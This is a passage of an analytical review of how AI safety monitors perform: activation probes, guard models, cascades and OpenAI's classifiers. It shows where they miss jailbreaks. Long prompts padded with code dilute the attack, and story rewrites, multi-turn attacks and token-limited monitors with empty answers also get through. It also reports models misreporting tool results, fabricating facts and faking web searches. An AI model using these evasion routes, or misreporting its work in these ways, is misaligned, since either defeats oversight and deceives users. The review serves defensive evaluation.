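The test prompts differ from the training prompts on purpose. The harmless short prompts come from a different Google product and are all about coding, unlike those used for validation. The test also includes "hard negatives", which are legitimate cybersecurity questions that look like attacks. Besides short attacks, it includes four variations: long prompts, multi-turn conversations, short attacks disguised with publicly known jailbreaks, and short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro has rewritten as stories.

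To make the long prompts, the researchers surrounded a request with source code from public repositories. The harmless prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request comes at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The training data contains no long prompts. According to an appendix, the main experiments used long prompts only for the final evaluation, but the appendix on sample sizes lists 631 of them under validation, so the researchers may also have used long prompts to set the thresholds.

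For comparison, the researchers gave three Gemini models written instructions to classify the same prompts. Pro is the largest, Flash is smaller, and Flash Lite is the cheapest. The figures below are percentages.

| Check | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Published weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
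| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 20.65 | 0.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01 | 13.42 | 20.85 | 33.87 | 0.2 | 2.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37 | 55.41 | 27.41 | 41.76 | 0.2 | 3.71 |
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 47.56 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 43.39 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 29.34 | 35.50 | 1.17 | 2.38 |
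| Rolling-window probe (selected) | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 42.46 | 1.23 | 2.64 |
| Rolling-window probe, scored by its highest single tokens | 8.12 | 1.73 | 22.01 | 22.97 | 1.85 | 2.50 |

Pro missed more attacks than Flash in every category, but it wrongly flagged 6.71% of the short hard negatives, compared with 14.09% for Flash. Pro's boundary between legitimate and harmful requests seems to have been more lenient. Flash is therefore the better baseline for counting misses, even though it costs less.

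### Flash and Flash Lite in four cells

Results for the two smaller language models cover all four cells of the comparison described earlier. Short prompts represent the pilot conditions, and long prompts represent one part of routine use.

| Attacks missed | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% |
| Flash Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% |

loss from substitution = 11.37 − 8.58 = 2.79 points

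loss from transfer = 6.06 − 8.58 = −2.52 points

interaction = (55.41 − 11.37) − (6.06 − 8.58) = 46.56 points

Suppose a developer tests both models on short prompts but only Flash on long ones. All three results look reassuring. Adding the loss from switching to Flash Lite and the loss from longer prompts to Flash's original 8.58% miss rate predicts that Flash Lite will miss 8.85% of long attacks. It actually misses 55.41%.

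The first two losses could both be zero. The percentages for both models fit test sets of 431 short attacks and 231 long ones. If those are the sizes, the 2.79 points come from a difference of 12 prompts, and each of the two losses has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, assuming the prompts are independent. The interaction is much larger than its margin of about 8 points. That margin would be wider if the same requests recur in several positions, as the design of the long set suggests. With only 77 different requests, each in three positions, it would be about 13 points.

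The long attacks also use different requests from the short ones, so Flash may have missed fewer of them simply because those requests were easier to recognise. This matters less for how the gap between Flash and Flash Lite changes from short to long attacks, because both models were tested on the same prompts within each column.

Flash Lite's false alarms gave no warning of the problem. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and only 0.2% of ordinary long ones.

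The older probes did even worse. The attention probe's miss rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher than Flash's on short attacks, but 82 points higher on long ones. The plain-average probe missed practically everything, as expected from the arithmetic.

### Other evidence on length

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) found a similarly sharp drop in guard models' performance on much shorter texts. They hid a harmful passage in harmless Wikipedia text and varied the total length from about 250 to about 32,000 words. Across 15 set-ups, recall fell by 50 points on average, while the share of harmless texts correctly classified fell by only 1.3 points. Two of the models, WildGuard-7B and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, had similar recall at the shortest length (86% and 84%), but at the longest length WildGuard's recall was 0.1% and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's was 69%.

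A guard model might miss harmful content in a long text because the harmful part is a small share of it, or because the model handles all long texts badly. To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues made a second set of texts filled entirely with copies of the harmful passage. Recall on this set fell by 18 points between the shortest and longest texts, compared with 51 points when the filler was harmless, so most of the loss comes from the harmful part being diluted.

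They also measured attention inside six of the models. The share going to the harmful passage was three to five times smaller in the longest texts than in the shortest. Recall rose from 48% to 70% when they showed the models only that passage, but fell to 24% when they showed an equal amount of random filler instead, so shortening the text helps only if the harmful part is kept. Language models compute attention with the same kind of exponential weighting as an attention probe, so dilution may also be why Flash Lite failed.

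The position of the harmful text can also matter. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reports that language models detect harmful content most reliably at the beginning of a long input. The Google DeepMind figures combine results from three positions, but an attacker can choose whichever works best.

### How the headline error hides the misses

The last column of the results table shows the study's headline measure, a weighted average of five miss rates and four false alarm rates. According to the paper, the weights are 50 for each false alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for each miss rate, and 2 for each false alarm rate on hard negatives. False alarms on ordinary traffic are weighted so heavily because attacks are rare.

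On this measure, the attention probe has a lower error (3.53%) than Flash Lite (3.71%), even though it missed 88% of long attacks and Flash Lite missed 55%. The probe raised fewer false alarms. It flagged none of the ordinary long prompts in the test, which counts heavily in this measure. But a probe that dilutes long attacks until they look harmless will also tend not to flag harmless long prompts, so the same fault may partly explain both the missed attacks and the lack of false alarms.

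The stated weights do not reproduce the published figures. Applied to the nine published error rates, they give about 7.3% for the attention probe and 6.7% for Flash Lite, reversing their published order. If misses get a weight of 2 instead of 5, the formula matches the published error of all 16 checks in the study to within rounding. The ranking thus seems to count one point of false alarms on ordinary traffic as much as 25 points of misses on one kind of attack, whereas the paper's text gives the ratio as ten to one.

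With either weight, missing most attacks of one kind adds only a few points to the total error. The attention probe misses 88% of long attacks, which adds 3.4 points to its error with a weight of 5 and 1.5 points with a weight of 2. Attackers choose their methods, so attacks don't arrive in the fixed proportions that would make this weighting reasonable. Anyone who learns that pasting in a few code repositories defeats the check can do so every time. The worst miss rate on an easy method is therefore a better measure of protection than the average.

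The researchers also used the weights to set the probes' thresholds, so the weights affect more than the ranking. In an earlier version of the work, which gave misses a nominal weight of 1, the attention probe missed 92% of long attacks but still scored 0.94%, level with Pro and better than Flash's 1.32%. The selected probe missed 17% of short attacks under that weighting and misses 9% under the current one. The team changed the weighting because the miss rates were extremely high, and it published both sets of results.

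### Two ways to repair the probe, and a cascade

The direct remedy is to train on long prompts. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.34% of long attacks, so the design can handle long prompts if it is trained on them. But training cost 22 times as much. A probe learns from the activations at every token, and those for a large set of million-token prompts do not fit in the memory of the specialised chips used for training, so engineers have to keep moving data in and out. The developer bears this cost again whenever it retrains the probe, for example for a new Gemini model, but checking each prompt costs no more than before.

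The other remedy is a better way of combining the token scores. The rolling-window probe was trained without long prompts and missed 3.03% of long attacks, half as many as Flash. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. The best of the roughly 2,500 probe designs it tried missed 4.76% of long attacks. This result is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the designs were scored partly on long prompts during the search.

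Both new designs rely on maxima, and the results also show that taking a maximum can produce many false positives. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 1.23% of ordinary long ones, but some alternatives did far worse. One, which took the highest single-token scores, missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the ordinary long prompts. Averaging scores within a small window before taking the maximum, as Anthropic's probe also does, seems to avoid most of these false positives.

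He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that such probes still rely too much on a few tokens. In their examples, a probe flags a harmless professional question because it contains sensitive biological terms. Their own probe averages the eight highest-scoring windows, so several passages have to look suspicious before it raises an alarm. At a false positive rate of 1%, its recall was about 36% higher, in relative terms, than that of strong existing probes that also score text as it arrives. The Google DeepMind design was among the probes they compared. But the weapons-related exchanges in their tests average about 3,000 tokens. A short harmful request in a million-token prompt might not fill eight suspicious windows, and they did not test that case.

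Guard models have a similar remedy. Chen and colleagues split a long text into pieces and checked each one separately, so that harmful text makes up a larger share of the piece that contains it. With settings chosen by text length, this improved the average performance of six guard models by 22%. But the guard model has to run once for every piece, which adds to the running cost, and each extra piece is another chance of a false alarm.

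The study's third proposal is a two-threshold cascade, in which the new probe refers only borderline prompts to a language model. The best combination consulted Flash on about 8% of prompts, at roughly one fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything, and had a lower error than Flash alone. If every prompt cost the same to read, 8% of them would cost about a twelfth as much as all of them. The forwarded prompts must therefore be cheaper than average, presumably because they are shorter. (One passage in an appendix gives the forwarded share as 3%.)

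If the old attention probe screened prompts first, many long attacks would never reach Flash. The choice of second stage matters just as much. Flash Lite would cost less than Flash, but it missed more than half of the long attacks in the test, so it could miss many of the attacks the probe forwarded.

### Where the new probes are still weak

The selected probe and Flash both miss 8.58% of short attacks. On multi-turn attacks, the probe misses 26.25% and Flash 13.51%. On attacks rewritten as stories, the probe misses 42.46% and Flash 20.65%. Because the two perform equally on short attacks, the gaps of about 13 and 22 points come entirely from the interaction between replacing Flash with the probe and changing the type of attack. The new design removed the interaction for long prompts but not for these two types of attack. More training data might help with multi-turn attacks, since only 41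 of the 3,175 training examples were of that kind.

One variant of the rolling-window probe, trained as before but scoring each prompt by its highest-scoring token, did better on the rewritten attacks. It missed 22.97% of them, close to Flash's rate, but it also flagged more ordinary long prompts, 1.85%. In the results table, its weighted error is 2.50%, worse than Flash's 2.04% and Pro's 2.21%, although the paper's text claims that it outperforms all the language models. Recalculating the error with the stated weight of 5 for misses puts the variant ahead of Pro but still behind Flash.

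The researchers chose the other version as their main probe because this variant's results were much less certain. The error bars are wide, and most of them overlap. For a probe, they show how far the result might move if the team trained another 100 copies and picked the best. For a language model, they show the uncertainty from using a limited number of test prompts, which also affects the probes but isn't included in their error bars. On the long attacks, the selected probe missed 7 of 231 (3.03%) and Flash missed 14 (6.06%), which is weak evidence that the probe is better. The evidence that the new probes beat the older designs is much stronger. When the researchers simulated repeating the whole selection process, the selected probe beat the attention probe more than 99% of the time, but it beat the AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time.

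The team says its findings informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. However, all the published miss rates come from constructed test sets, and no paid attackers tried to defeat these probes as they did with Anthropic's. For the rewritten attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried once to disguise each request, and an automated judge checked that the disguised version still drew a harmful answer. The researchers had first built an attacker that learned from its failures over ten turns, but it did no better than repeating the first turn. The selected probe already misses two in five of the simple disguises, and an attacker who studied it for weeks might find much more effective ones.

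## Small guard models and checks run to a fixed budget

Anthropic and Google could build their probes because they own the models they guard. A company that rents a model over the internet usually cannot read its activations. It can instead download a ready-made guard model, train a simple text classifier, or send part of its traffic to a larger model. It usually also has a limit on cost or on how long users can wait. These cheaper options lose little performance on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data some lose a few points and others miss most attacks. Model size often isn't the main reason for the loss.

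### Classifiers that run on ordinary processors

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers that run on an ordinary processor with models that need a graphics processor (GPU), the more expensive hardware used for language models. The classifiers in the first group use weighted counts of words or letter sequences. They include a support vector machine (SVM), which draws a single boundary between harmful and harmless prompts, and LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. The GPU models are Mamba-130M, a small language model, and lightly retrained versions of DeBERTa-v3 and Google's Gemma 2B.

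The prompts come from nine public collections of jailbreaks and dangerous requests. In the familiar test, the training and test prompts are drawn at random from all nine. In the unfamiliar test, the classifiers are trained on four collections and tested on 3,196 harmful and 100 harmless prompts from the other five. The error rates below are calculated from the published recall and precision.

| Classifier | Time per prompt | Cost per million prompts | Familiar attacks missed | Unfamiliar attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged in unfamiliar test, of 100 |
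|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 3.4 ms | $0.17 | 4.5% | 73.0% | 7 |
| LightGBM | 49.4 ms | $2.77 | 4.1% | 74.0% | 3 |
| Mamba-130M | 24.3 ms | $6.80 | 4.4% | 2.5% | 42 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 27.5 ms | $7.68 | 4.5% | 52.1% | 19 |
| Gemma 2B | 48.5 ms | $13.54 | 2.9% | 33.5% | 21 |

On familiar attacks, LightGBM's recall is 1.2 points lower than Gemma's. Gemma's recall is 30.6 points lower on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. If these two drops simply added together, LightGBM would miss about 35% of unfamiliar attacks, but it misses 74%, which is 39 points more. Part of the gap arises because Gemma flags more of everything, including about 21 of the 100 harmless prompts, while LightGBM flagged only 3. The rest arises because LightGBM, which works from word counts here, gives almost no weight to words that were absent from its training data, so a new kind of attack contains little that could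 raise its score.

Mamba had probably trained on the "unfamiliar" collections, which weakens the evidence that it solves the problem. Majhi and colleagues use one Mamba checkpoint for all the tests, and the training data for the familiar test include all nine collections. Such exposure makes a large difference to scores. Gemma's F1 on the unfamiliar test rose from 0.795 to 0.997 after training on the mixed data, and an appendix gives LightGBM 0.99 on the same prompts, against 0.41 in the main results. F1 is also a poor guide on this test, because a classifier that flags everything scores 0.985. Mamba scored 0.981 while flagging 42 of the 100 harmless prompts.

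The paper's other surprising claim, that LightGBM handles disguised spelling better than Gemma, is equally doubtful. LightGBM's F1 on prompts with swapped letters and invisible characters is 0.948 in the main results but 0.35 in the appendices. The most likely explanation is that the higher figure comes from a version trained on disguised prompts.

Majhi and colleagues combined these parts into GuardChain, a three-stage pipeline. A list of text patterns handles the obvious cases, LightGBM scores the rest, and Mamba decides only those with a LightGBM score between 0.35 and 0.65. The first two stages missed 2,307 of 3,196 unfamiliar attacks. Mamba caught 397 of these, which left 1,910 missed, or 60% of all the unfamiliar attacks. Majhi and colleagues write in the abstract that the GPU stage, Mamba, "recovers the out-of-distribution failures", but most of the failures never reached it because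 LightGBM had confidently scored them as harmless. Any cascade has this limit, because later stages can correct only the cases passed to them. On familiar prompts the pipeline did worse than LightGBM alone (F1 of 0.91 against 0.97), because the text patterns made errors that no later stage could correct.

Using LightGBM instead of Gemma would save little money. At the hypothetical service with 10 million exchanges a day, Gemma would cost about $135 a day and LightGBM about $28, a difference of roughly one reviewer's daily wage. These estimates use rental prices and assume prompts are processed one at a time, with no spare capacity for busy hours. Even if the true costs were ten times higher, they would still be far below the cost of reviewing false flags. LightGBM isn't faster than Gemma, and only the SVM is meaningfully faster. The reason to choose LightGBM is that it doesn't need a GPU.

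### Small and large versions of the same guard

Developers often release the same guard model in several sizes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by Astroware on its own product, compares versions with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) includes results for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard on two sets of multilingual prompts. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which the strict setting counts as unsafe and the loose setting counts as safe.

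| Guard and test | Smaller version, F1 | 4-billion version, F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard, English | 90.9 | 92.0 | 1.1 |
| HaloGuard, multilingual | 86.1 | 88.0 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3Guard strict, easier multilingual set | 83.1 | 86.3 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3Guard strict, harder multilingual set | 75.5 | 81.9 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3Guard loose, easier multilingual set | 80.3 | 82.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3Guard loose, harder multilingual set | 41.7 | 46.2 | 4.5 |

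The gap roughly doubles on the harder material in each case, but it is still small compared with the other differences in the table. On the harder set, switching from loose to strict raises F1 by about 35 points at either size, without extra computation. A deployer who paid for the larger model but left it on the loose setting would therefore get far worse results on that set than one who ran the small model on strict. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that even the 8-billion version's F1 on the loose setting fell from 84 to 52 between two multilingual test sets.

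Guard models can face unfamiliar tasks as well as unfamiliar languages. *UniGuard* (2026) tested guards with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters on kinds of safety task that were not in their training data. The larger models did only marginally better, and the 8-billion model did not consistently beat the 4-billion one. The developers conclude that the structure of the training data matters more than model size.

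A commercial guard's training data may include almost any public attack, so it is hard to know what is unfamiliar to it. To avoid this problem, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained their own guards on a deliberately narrow set of about 85,000 conversations. They then tested the guards on seven kinds of failure excluded from that set, such as jailbreaks, insecure code, extreme flattery, and an assistant lying about whether a tool had worked. With thresholds that kept false positives low on familiar conversations, average recall was 39%.

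Recall rose with model size, but Feng and colleagues improved it more, at lower cost, by adding detectors that measure how unusual a conversation is. These detectors use either how improbable the text is under a language model or how far the model's activations lie from those for the training data. Adding them raised recall to 45%, and a small guard with such a detector beat a guard 20 times larger without one. The detectors also cause false alarms on harmless but unusual conversations. The researchers included harmless conversations in Swahili to measure this, since a deployer whose users start writing in a new language would otherwise flag many of their harmless conversations.

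The evidence is mixed on whether larger guards perform better. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that write out their reasoning, found that larger versions within a guard family consistently detected more. Young found the reverse in two families, with ShieldGemma-2B ahead of ShieldGemma-9B and LlamaGuard-3-1B ahead of its 8-billion-parameter version, and suggests that larger models may memorise public benchmarks. LlamaGuard-3-1B was also among the guards whose performance fell least on Young's newly written prompts. But it caught essentially no jailbreaks, familiar or unfamiliar, in tests by Majhi and colleagues. Its categories cover harmful content, while a typical prompt in those tests tries to make a model ignore its instructions without mentioning anything harmful. A guard that performs well on unfamiliar prompts can therefore still fail on a kind of harm it was not built to detect.

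Small changes in wording can also change a guard's verdict. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guards with 1 or 2 billion parameters scored paraphrases of the same text inconsistently, in much the same pattern as larger guards. Extra training on paraphrases made the scores much more consistent at both sizes.

### Calibrate-Then-Delegate

GuardChain forwards prompts to a costly model when its cheap classifier is unsure. This wastes money when the costly model would do no better, and it misses the cases where the cheap one is confidently wrong. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) instead forwards the inputs on which the costly model is likely to improve the decision. The method needs access to a model's activations, so it suits deployers who run an open model themselves.

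A safety probe scores every input. On labelled examples the deployer also runs the expert and computes the "delegation value" of each call:

delegation value = expert's probability for the correct label − probe's probability for the correct label

In one of the paper's examples, the correct label for a routine radiology report is "low-stakes". The probe gave that label a probability of about 95%, and the expert gave it almost zero. The delegation value is therefore about −0.95, and calling the expert would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In real use nobody knows the correct label, so the deployer trains a second probe to predict the delegation value from the activations. The system calls the expert when this prediction exceeds a threshold.

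The deployer chooses the threshold using a calibration set. The first 30% of the set is used to discard thresholds that cost more than another without performing better. The deployer then runs a statistical test on each remaining threshold with the other 70%, starting with the most promising. Suppose the expert may see at most 30% of inputs. A threshold passes if so few calibration inputs score above it that a true rate above 30% is implausible. With 555 test inputs and 90% confidence, that means about 150 inputs or fewer, or 27%. Testing stops at the first threshold that fails, which keeps the overall chance of a wrong approval at 10%. The deployer then picks the approved threshold with the best estimated performance.

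The deployer can instead guarantee a minimum level of performance, such as 80% accuracy, and choose the approved threshold with the fewest expert calls. The system can always stay within a budget by never calling the expert, but if no threshold can guarantee the required performance, the procedure returns none.

Pona and colleagues tested the method on four datasets: conversations about online harm, clinical notes, doctor–patient dialogues, and exchanges where an assistant uses tools. Half the inputs in each set were high-stakes and half were low-stakes, and the task was to tell them apart. The probes read a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and the expert was Gemma 3 with 27 billion. With a budget to send 35% of inputs to the expert, the method was 2.8 points more accurate than forwarding by uncertainty. The lead was 6.6 points when the expert was the small Llama model itself, which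 was worse than the probe on average. In that setup, the method sent only about 35% of inputs to the expert even when the budget allowed 80%, because sending more would have made the results worse.

The performance guarantee held across 500 random splits of the data. With a target of 80% accuracy at 90% confidence, the guaranteed method fell short in 5.6% of splits, compared with 43.6% for a simpler method that picked a threshold that had reached 80% on the calibration data. But the guaranteed method called the expert on 45% of inputs, while the simpler one did so on 21%, and it returned no threshold in a third of the splits.

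### When deployment differs from calibration

Both guarantees assume that deployment inputs are drawn independently from the same source as the calibration inputs. If the mix of inputs changes, the method can exceed its budget. With a budget of 20% for all four datasets combined, it sent 31.8% of the online-harm conversations to the strong expert and only 7.5% of the tool-use exchanges. A deployer whose traffic shifted entirely to online-harm conversations would therefore exceed the budget by more than half, even if every conversation resembled one in the calibration set.

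New kinds of attack can raise costs and weaken protection at the same time. GuardChain sent 1.9% of familiar prompts to its GPU stage and 20.3% of unfamiliar ones. An operator who had budgeted for the familiar rate would have paid for about ten times as many GPU calls as planned and still missed 60% of the attacks. Operators can cap these calls, but then they have to decide how to handle inputs above the cap.

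The component that predicts when to call the expert can also fail on new data. Majhi and colleagues trained a small model to choose which prompts to forward. It forwarded about 1% of familiar prompts, with good results, but only 0.4% of disguised prompts, on which LightGBM failed badly. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested other ways of predicting a guard's errors on datasets left out of training. Two methods that prompt a language model with examples improved on the guard's own accuracy in 11 of 13 datasets. Methods based on small trained networks did worse, though they needed much less computing. Pona and colleagues' second probe needs even less computing, but all their tests used the same four datasets for training and evaluation.

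Someone therefore has to watch for shifts in the data after deployment and recalibrate when they occur, because until then the operator's figure describes older data.

### How many harmful examples a guarantee needs

When harm is rare, a deployer needs a bound on the check's miss rate, the share of harmful exchanges it passes, rather than a guarantee of accuracy. At the hypothetical service, where 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful, a check that passes everything is 99.999% accurate but misses all 100. The deployer can bound the miss rate only by testing the check on harmful examples.

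If the true miss rate is m and the examples are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n harmful examples is (1 − m)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

No misses in 300 examples therefore gives an upper bound on the miss rate of about 1%, and a bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 examples. A single miss raises the number needed for a 1% bound from 300 to about 470. With 15 misses in 300, the observed rate is 5% and the upper bound is about 7.6%. The test portion of Pona and colleagues' calibration set has about 555 inputs, half of them high-stakes, so a check that caught every high-stakes input would still have an upper bound of about 1.1%.

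The same arithmetic applies to false positives, where examples are easier to find but the required rates are much lower. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports that two language models flagged none of 1,000 harmless prompts. Using a slightly more cautious interval, Leong puts the upper bound on the false positive rate at 0.37%. At 10 million exchanges a day, that would allow up to 37,000 false flags daily.

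Real traffic yields harmful examples very slowly. Even if the hypothetical service found every harmful exchange, it would need three days to collect 300 and a month to collect 3,000. Developers therefore write examples or take them from public collections, and the bound on the miss rate then applies only to attacks of that kind. LightGBM missed 131 of 3,168 familiar attacks, so its miss rate on them is below 5% with high confidence, but it missed 74% of the unfamiliar ones. Ten rewordings of one request provide much less evidence than ten separate requests, and examples used to choose the threshold cannot count towards the bound.

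### Monitors that run out of tokens

Some deployers use a reasoning model as the monitor and limit its output tokens to save money. The model writes hidden reasoning before its visible answer, and both count towards the limit. If the reasoning alone reaches the limit, the answer is empty.

Leong asked three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the risk of 100 prompts with a single number. With a limit of 16 tokens, none returned a valid score for any prompt. With a limit of 500 tokens, they returned 100, 100 and 99 valid scores and separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly.

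Between these extremes, harmful prompts needed more tokens than harmless ones. For o3, half of the simple harmless prompts got a valid score at a limit of 46 tokens, but it took 117 tokens for half of the harmful ones to get one. The harmful prompts were also longer and ended in a string of characters designed to fool classifiers, so the difference may not come from the harm itself. Whatever the cause, a developer who tested an 80-token limit on ordinary traffic would see no problem. At that limit, Leong's fitted curve gives more than 99% valid scores on the harmless prompts, while the measured figure for the harmful ones was about 13%.

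The software around the monitor needs a default for empty answers, and that default may decide more cases than the monitor does. Letting unscored prompts pass at a limit of 80 tokens means about 87% of those harmful prompts get through unchecked. Blocking unscored prompts stops the harmful ones, but at a lower limit of 46 tokens it would also block half of the harmless ones. Retrying with a higher limit avoids both errors at little cost when most traffic is simple and harmless, but some users wait longer, and an attacker can run up the bill with prompts that need long reasoning.

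Retrying does not always produce a score. With at least 200 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still returned no valid score for any of ten harmful prompts, though they scored harmless ones normally. Leong suggests treating a missing score as a warning but has not tested this. These are 2025 models, and the exact thresholds may not apply to newer ones.

The default score for empty answers can also distort a measurement. Leong's software at first gave empty answers the highest risk score, so 12 of 31 models appeared to rate every prompt as dangerous. Leong initially thought this was due to how developers had trained the models. Discarding the empty answers would have caused the opposite error. With o3 limited to 80 tokens, it would reduce the share of harmful prompts from half of the test set to only about 12% of the scored set.

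The same choice affects any bound on the miss rate. Suppose a deployer calibrates with 300 harmful prompts at that limit, and the monitor scores about 40 and flags all of them. If the deployer excludes the other 260 or so as invalid, the recorded miss rate is zero. If the live system lets unscored prompts pass, its miss rate on the full 300 is about 87%.

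## OpenAI's monitors: measured before release and in use

OpenAI uses automated monitors both to block dangerous answers and to count how often its models misbehave. In 2025 it published the recall of a blocking monitor, but the figure came from test sets, so it doesn't show how many dangerous exchanges the monitor misses in live traffic. For counting, OpenAI took the rarer step of forecasting how often a new model would misbehave and comparing the forecasts with what happened after release. The forecasts predicted some large changes, but overall they did no better than assuming that nothing would change.

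### A topic classifier and a reasoning model

Developers publish system cards to describe a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's July 2025 card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use tools such as a browser, describes a two-tier monitor against biological misuse. A fast classifier checks only whether a text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model determines which category of biological threat it belongs to, if any, and whether the user may see it. The monitor runs on all of the agent's traffic and checks users' messages, tool calls and final answers.

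The first tier has an easier task than the first stage of Anthropic's cascade, which has to estimate harm. But every harmless question that the first tier recognises as biology goes on to the expensive tier.

| Tier | What it has to recognise | Test set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology | Sample representing production traffic, with synthetic labels | 96.0% | 73.7% |
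| Reasoning model | Dangerous content within biology | Difficult cases labelled by biology experts | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI set the first tier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology items. For every 100 biology items, the classifier forwards 96 to the second tier, along with about 34 items on other subjects. Those extra items use some computation but needn't inconvenience users, since the second tier can clear them. The 96% is recall on all biology, most of which is harmless, so recall on dangerous biology could be higher or lower. "Synthetic labels" presumably means that a model labeled the items, in which case the 96% measures agreement with that model.

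The second tier's test was deliberately hard, with jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk research. The 83.8% may therefore understate recall on more typical dangerous content. The test set is also not useful for measuring progress, because the earlier version would, by definition, have caught none of those jailbreaks.

The precision figure is harder to interpret, because OpenAI doesn't say what share of the test examples were dangerous. A precision of 64.7% implies a false positive rate of about 46% if half of them were, but about 11% if a fifth were.

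Multiplying the two recalls gives about 80% for the whole system, but this is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different test sets and the first doesn't measure dangerous content. OpenAI also searches production traffic for successful jailbreaks and fixes the weaknesses it finds. These searches reveal some failures, but not the share of dangerous exchanges that the system misses.

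In the March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI describes the same design for cybersecurity but gives no recall or precision with the description. The classifiers' role also varies by product. Where OpenAI retains no customer data and the user has not joined its vetted-access programme, the classifiers block high-risk messages, so a miss lets a message through. Where OpenAI does retain data, it monitors use and acts against malicious accounts afterwards, so a miss delays or prevents that action. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the model without its production classifiers, so those tests don't measure the classifiers' performance.

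### Forecasting a release from old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI made its forecasts. OpenAI took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next reply, and an automated grader checked it for unwanted behaviour. The forecast for each kind of unwanted behaviour was the share of replies that showed it. After the release, the same grader checked the new model's real replies.

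This avoids two weaknesses of traditional safety tests, which use unusually difficult prompts and often look like tests to the model. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests.

The study tracks 20 behaviours. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as misreporting what a tool returned. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the replies, and for those nine it also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The data cover about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For the main test, the researchers forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour from conversations with GPT-5.2.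 The table gives some of the results per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Observed, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Observed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
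| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in misreported tool results almost exactly. It was wrong about calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear, but it tripled, to 21 times the forecast. The forecast was also too low for eight of the eleven kinds of disallowed content, and low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones when deciding whether to release a model.

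The first baseline was OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. It covers nine kinds of disallowed content, so three releases give 27 changes in rates to predict. The simulation got the direction right for 20 and Challenging Prompts for 16. The paper's headline comparison, 92% against 54%, uses only the 13 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, of which the simulation got 12 right and Challenging Prompts 7. A developer can't know before release which rates will change by that much. Three of the six errors Challenging Prompts made on these 13 concern extremism, where it scored every model at 0% and so predicted no change. On the other 10, the simulation got 9 right and Challenging Prompts 7.

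The second baseline assumes that every rate stays the same. The simulation beat it for 11 of the 20 behaviours but did slightly worse on average. The scoring rule, which the researchers chose in advance, penalises a forecast more heavily the less probable it made the observed count, so large errors on common behaviours count most. The simulation's total score would have been slightly worse than the baseline's even without calculator hacking. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had the smaller error for eight. The method therefore seems useful when a new model behaves differently, but adds errors when little has changed.

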